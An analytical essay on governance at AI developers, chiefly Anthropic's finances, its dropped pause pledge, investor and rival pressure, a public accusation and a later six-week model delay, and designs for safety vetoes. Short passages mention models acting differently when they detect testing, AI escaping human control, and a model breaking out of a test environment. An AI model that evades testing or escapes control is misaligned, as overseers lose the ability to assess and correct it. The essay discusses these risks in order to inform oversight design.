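Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing. The total is $263.6 billion, minus whatever it has spent since. A quarter with no revenue would use only 13 percent of that, so Anthropic could survive seven such quarters in a row. It is very unlikely to lose all its revenue, because customers could keep using the models already on sale.

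A shortage of cash would be a poor reason for Anthropic to refuse a 90-day halt, but losing its growth would be much more serious. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, its $895.4 billion of spending commitments would equal about 13 years of revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) similarly notes that only two companies other than banks had larger cash reserves at the end of June, but that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its committed spending.

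Managers could therefore sincerely tell a safety body that a delay threatened the company's future. Three months of lost sales would not threaten Anthropic's future, but the managers might be right if a rival used that time to win its customers permanently. The body's members would need their own financial advice to judge whether the claim was right.

### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

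Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind the models. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

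Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the safeguards the company will adopt whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing protections but no longer commits to pausing alone if it can't meet the stricter standards.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was already weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from October 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely, but they still consider the removal of the promise a loss, because breaking it publicly would have damaged Anthropic's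 reputation.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't. In both cases, a delay costs investors relatively little, because customers have no better model to switch to or because rivals have paid for similar precautions. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, when a delay would cost investors the most.

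Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company would find the strictest safeguards very hard to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had described one of its own top security standards as "currently not possible".

These reasons all involve competition. The policy argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports this remark.

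Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that achieving a large voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal of such policies. But a critic who commented on his post recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word and now expected nothing from it that would interfere much with its business plans.

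There is a good argument for dropping a promise the company would not have kept. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. But the same argument could justify removing almost any veto once it became expensive. If a company keeps its safety rules only while they cost it little money, investors have no reason to discount its shares because of them, and the rules give the public little protection.

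### Investors, rivals or politics?

Anthropic did not mention investors in its published reasons for weakening its pause commitment. OpenAI's investors wrote their demands for a restructuring into funding agreements, but no public document shows Anthropic's investors asking for a weaker commitment. They may have asked privately, and a company would be unlikely to disclose such pressure.

The three explanations are also hard to separate because each can work through the others. For example, investors may say nothing about safety and fund whichever developer has the best model. Managers would then fear falling behind because that would make it harder to raise the next funding round. This would be pressure from capital, even though the managers would truthfully describe it as competition.

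The explanations imply different remedies. If the need for money is the main problem, a company should become more willing to wait once it has plenty of cash. If competition is the problem, more cash will help only a little, and the company will wait when its rivals do. If politics is the problem, a change of government or public opinion could matter more than cash or what rivals do. Anthropic's policy fits the competition explanation best, since its remaining promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing and not on how much money the company has.

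Google's refusal to give DeepMind more independence is a clearer case of an owner protecting its control. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the laboratory's founders had spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure like those non-profits use. They thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google turned them down and planned for an ethics board made up mostly of its own senior executives to review the laboratory's work.

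DeepMind had little bargaining power by then, because it already belonged to Google and relied on it for money. Google would have kept paying for the research while giving up control of the results. But the founders of the parent company held a majority of its votes, so its decision reveals little about what ordinary shareholders would have demanded. The case mainly suggests that a laboratory should secure its independence before it is sold.

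Other powers have survived or grown. OpenAI's committee can still halt releases because two state attorneys general insisted on it. Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (2026) shows that a revision in April 2026 let the trustees request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also required the company to brief the trustees regularly. An earlier revision that month clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even when the policy did not require it.

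These additions give the trustees better information but no new power to stop a launch. They are also easy to reverse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees could object to losing a power, but the policy does not require their consent.

### Does profit eventually win?

Roberto Tallarita expects safety bodies at AI companies to weaken. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, an essay written after OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he argued that even creative forms of governance will have difficulty restraining the profit motive. Employees and investors helped reverse the dismissal within days, which fits his argument well.

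A safety power can be lost over time even if the pressure in any one year is small, because its opponents may need to succeed only once. If the power has a 10 percent chance of disappearing each year and is never restored, it has a 35 percent chance of lasting a decade. If the yearly chance is 2 percent, that rises to 82 percent. xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status after about a year, and hardly anyone noticed.

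The best reply to Tallarita is that outsiders can restore a safety body's power or make it harder to remove, as the attorneys general did at OpenAI. Employees who threaten to resign cannot overturn the committee's agreement with a state, but they could still make the committee reluctant to use its power.

Another reply is that safety can be profitable. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, notes that Anthropic's biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, to which it sells trust and predictability. In the prospectus, the founders reminded investors that the company had once held back its most capable model, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". That they opened with this suggests they did not expect it to deter investors.

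The profit motive supports some kinds of safety more than others. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon. The profit motive therefore gives a launch veto the least support against harms of this kind, where the veto matters most.

The long survival of Denmark's foundation-owned companies is a weaker reply, because their foundations rarely have to stop a company's best product.

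### The accusation against Anthropic, and the delay that followed

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

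The signatories disagree about much else. They include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Oliver Hart, whose theories of control and shareholder welfare bear directly on launch vetoes, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published a long explanation on the day the change took effect. The accusation about branding is harder to judge. If a reputation for safety attracts investors, a company has a reason to maintain it, but doing so may cost less than maintaining the safeguards. The statement did not noticeably discourage buyers when trading began the next day.

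Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to develop stronger safeguards, including protection against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

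Anthropic may have announced the delay partly to answer critics. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes growing criticism at the time from safety advocates who were once Anthropic's allies. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends on how companies build AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". He also proposes principles for legislation.

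Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This is the first case of a listed company devoted to AI delaying a major model for safety reasons. The price rise does not show that investors valued the caution, because they may have been reacting to news of a powerful model, as with Mythos Preview, or hoping that new laws would soon slow Anthropic's rivals too. The expected cost was also small. If a 90-day halt costs $7.9 billion in sales, a six-week halt costs about $3.7 billion. That is 0.3 percent of Anthropic's value at the offer price, which is less than its shares move on an ordinary day.

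As far as anyone outside the company knows, management made the decision to pause, so it did not test the trustees' power. Anthropic paused only after raising $117 billion, which fits the idea that a company with plenty of cash can afford to be careful. A simpler possible explanation is that this model was more dangerous than earlier ones.

### Which designs protect a veto at the lowest cost?

Nobody has measured what investors would charge for different kinds of safety body. The ratings below are judgments based on how each feature would change the frequency, length and cost of halts:

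| Feature | Likely cost to investors | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Listed triggers for a halt | Low | Moderate |
| Time limit on each halt | Lowers the cost of a veto | Weak unless renewable |
| Cash reserved for delays | Low at a rich company, high at a start-up | Moderate |
| Recorded overrides | Very low | Weak alone |
| Independent appointment | Moderate | Strong |
| Rules that bind all developers | Low for each company | Strongest, if enforced |

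If a company lists in advance the events that trigger a halt, investors can estimate how often halts will happen. But dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, which makes them weak triggers. Anthropic found that its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Slower studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. A better trigger would be an event that outsiders can check, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or an independent evaluator being unable to finish its work.

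Gadinis also wants a stronger independent evaluator, because companies often hide their own failures. Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, and that it does not monitor all of its own uses of them. A trigger based only on a company's own tests could therefore miss the most serious problems.

A fixed time limit stops a committee from withholding a product forever, but managers can wait for the halt to expire. A safer rule would let the committee renew a halt if it states what is still wrong and what would fix it. Anthropic's delay works similarly, as it is planned to last six weeks, with a review in January.

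Reserving cash weakens the financial case against a halt. Suppose Anthropic set aside $18.2 billion, enough to cover the shortfall in the table if revenue stayed the same. If it borrowed the money at 7 percent and earned 4 percent on it, the reserve would cost about $550 million a year. That would lower the company's value by about 0.4 percent at the 10 percent discount rate used in the valuation formula. Anthropic already has far more cash than this, so the actual cost would be close to zero. A start-up with six months of cash would have to raise more money before it could make the same promise.

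Sharma suggests that anyone who overrides a pause should have to record their name and reasons before the release. If managers bypass the rules, a board committee should hear about it promptly and impose clear consequences. A written record adds almost no burden and gives courts, regulators and shareholders something to examine later, but it cannot stop a determined chief executive from overriding a pause. Williams and Freund propose a stronger rule that would still add little burden: Anthropic would need its board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

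Independent appointment matters because a safety body's members may want something from the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to join management has a reason to avoid conflict with it. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before working for the company would cost investors very little.

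The body should also have to consent to any reduction in its own powers. This would cost investors more, because they could not easily remove the veto if its holders misused it. Letting a court or regulator remove members for serious misconduct would limit that risk without letting managers remove them.

Rules that bind every developer would reduce the cost of a halt the most. In the earlier example, a company's governance discount rose from 1 percent to 9 percent because half of its halts let a rival take the lead. If its rivals had to meet the same safety standard, the discount could fall back towards 1 percent. The rules would also remove Anthropic's main reason for refusing to promise to pause when its rivals don't. Its policy recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, and that countries coordinate their standards. Until countries do so, a developer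 in one country could lose customers to a less careful rival in another.
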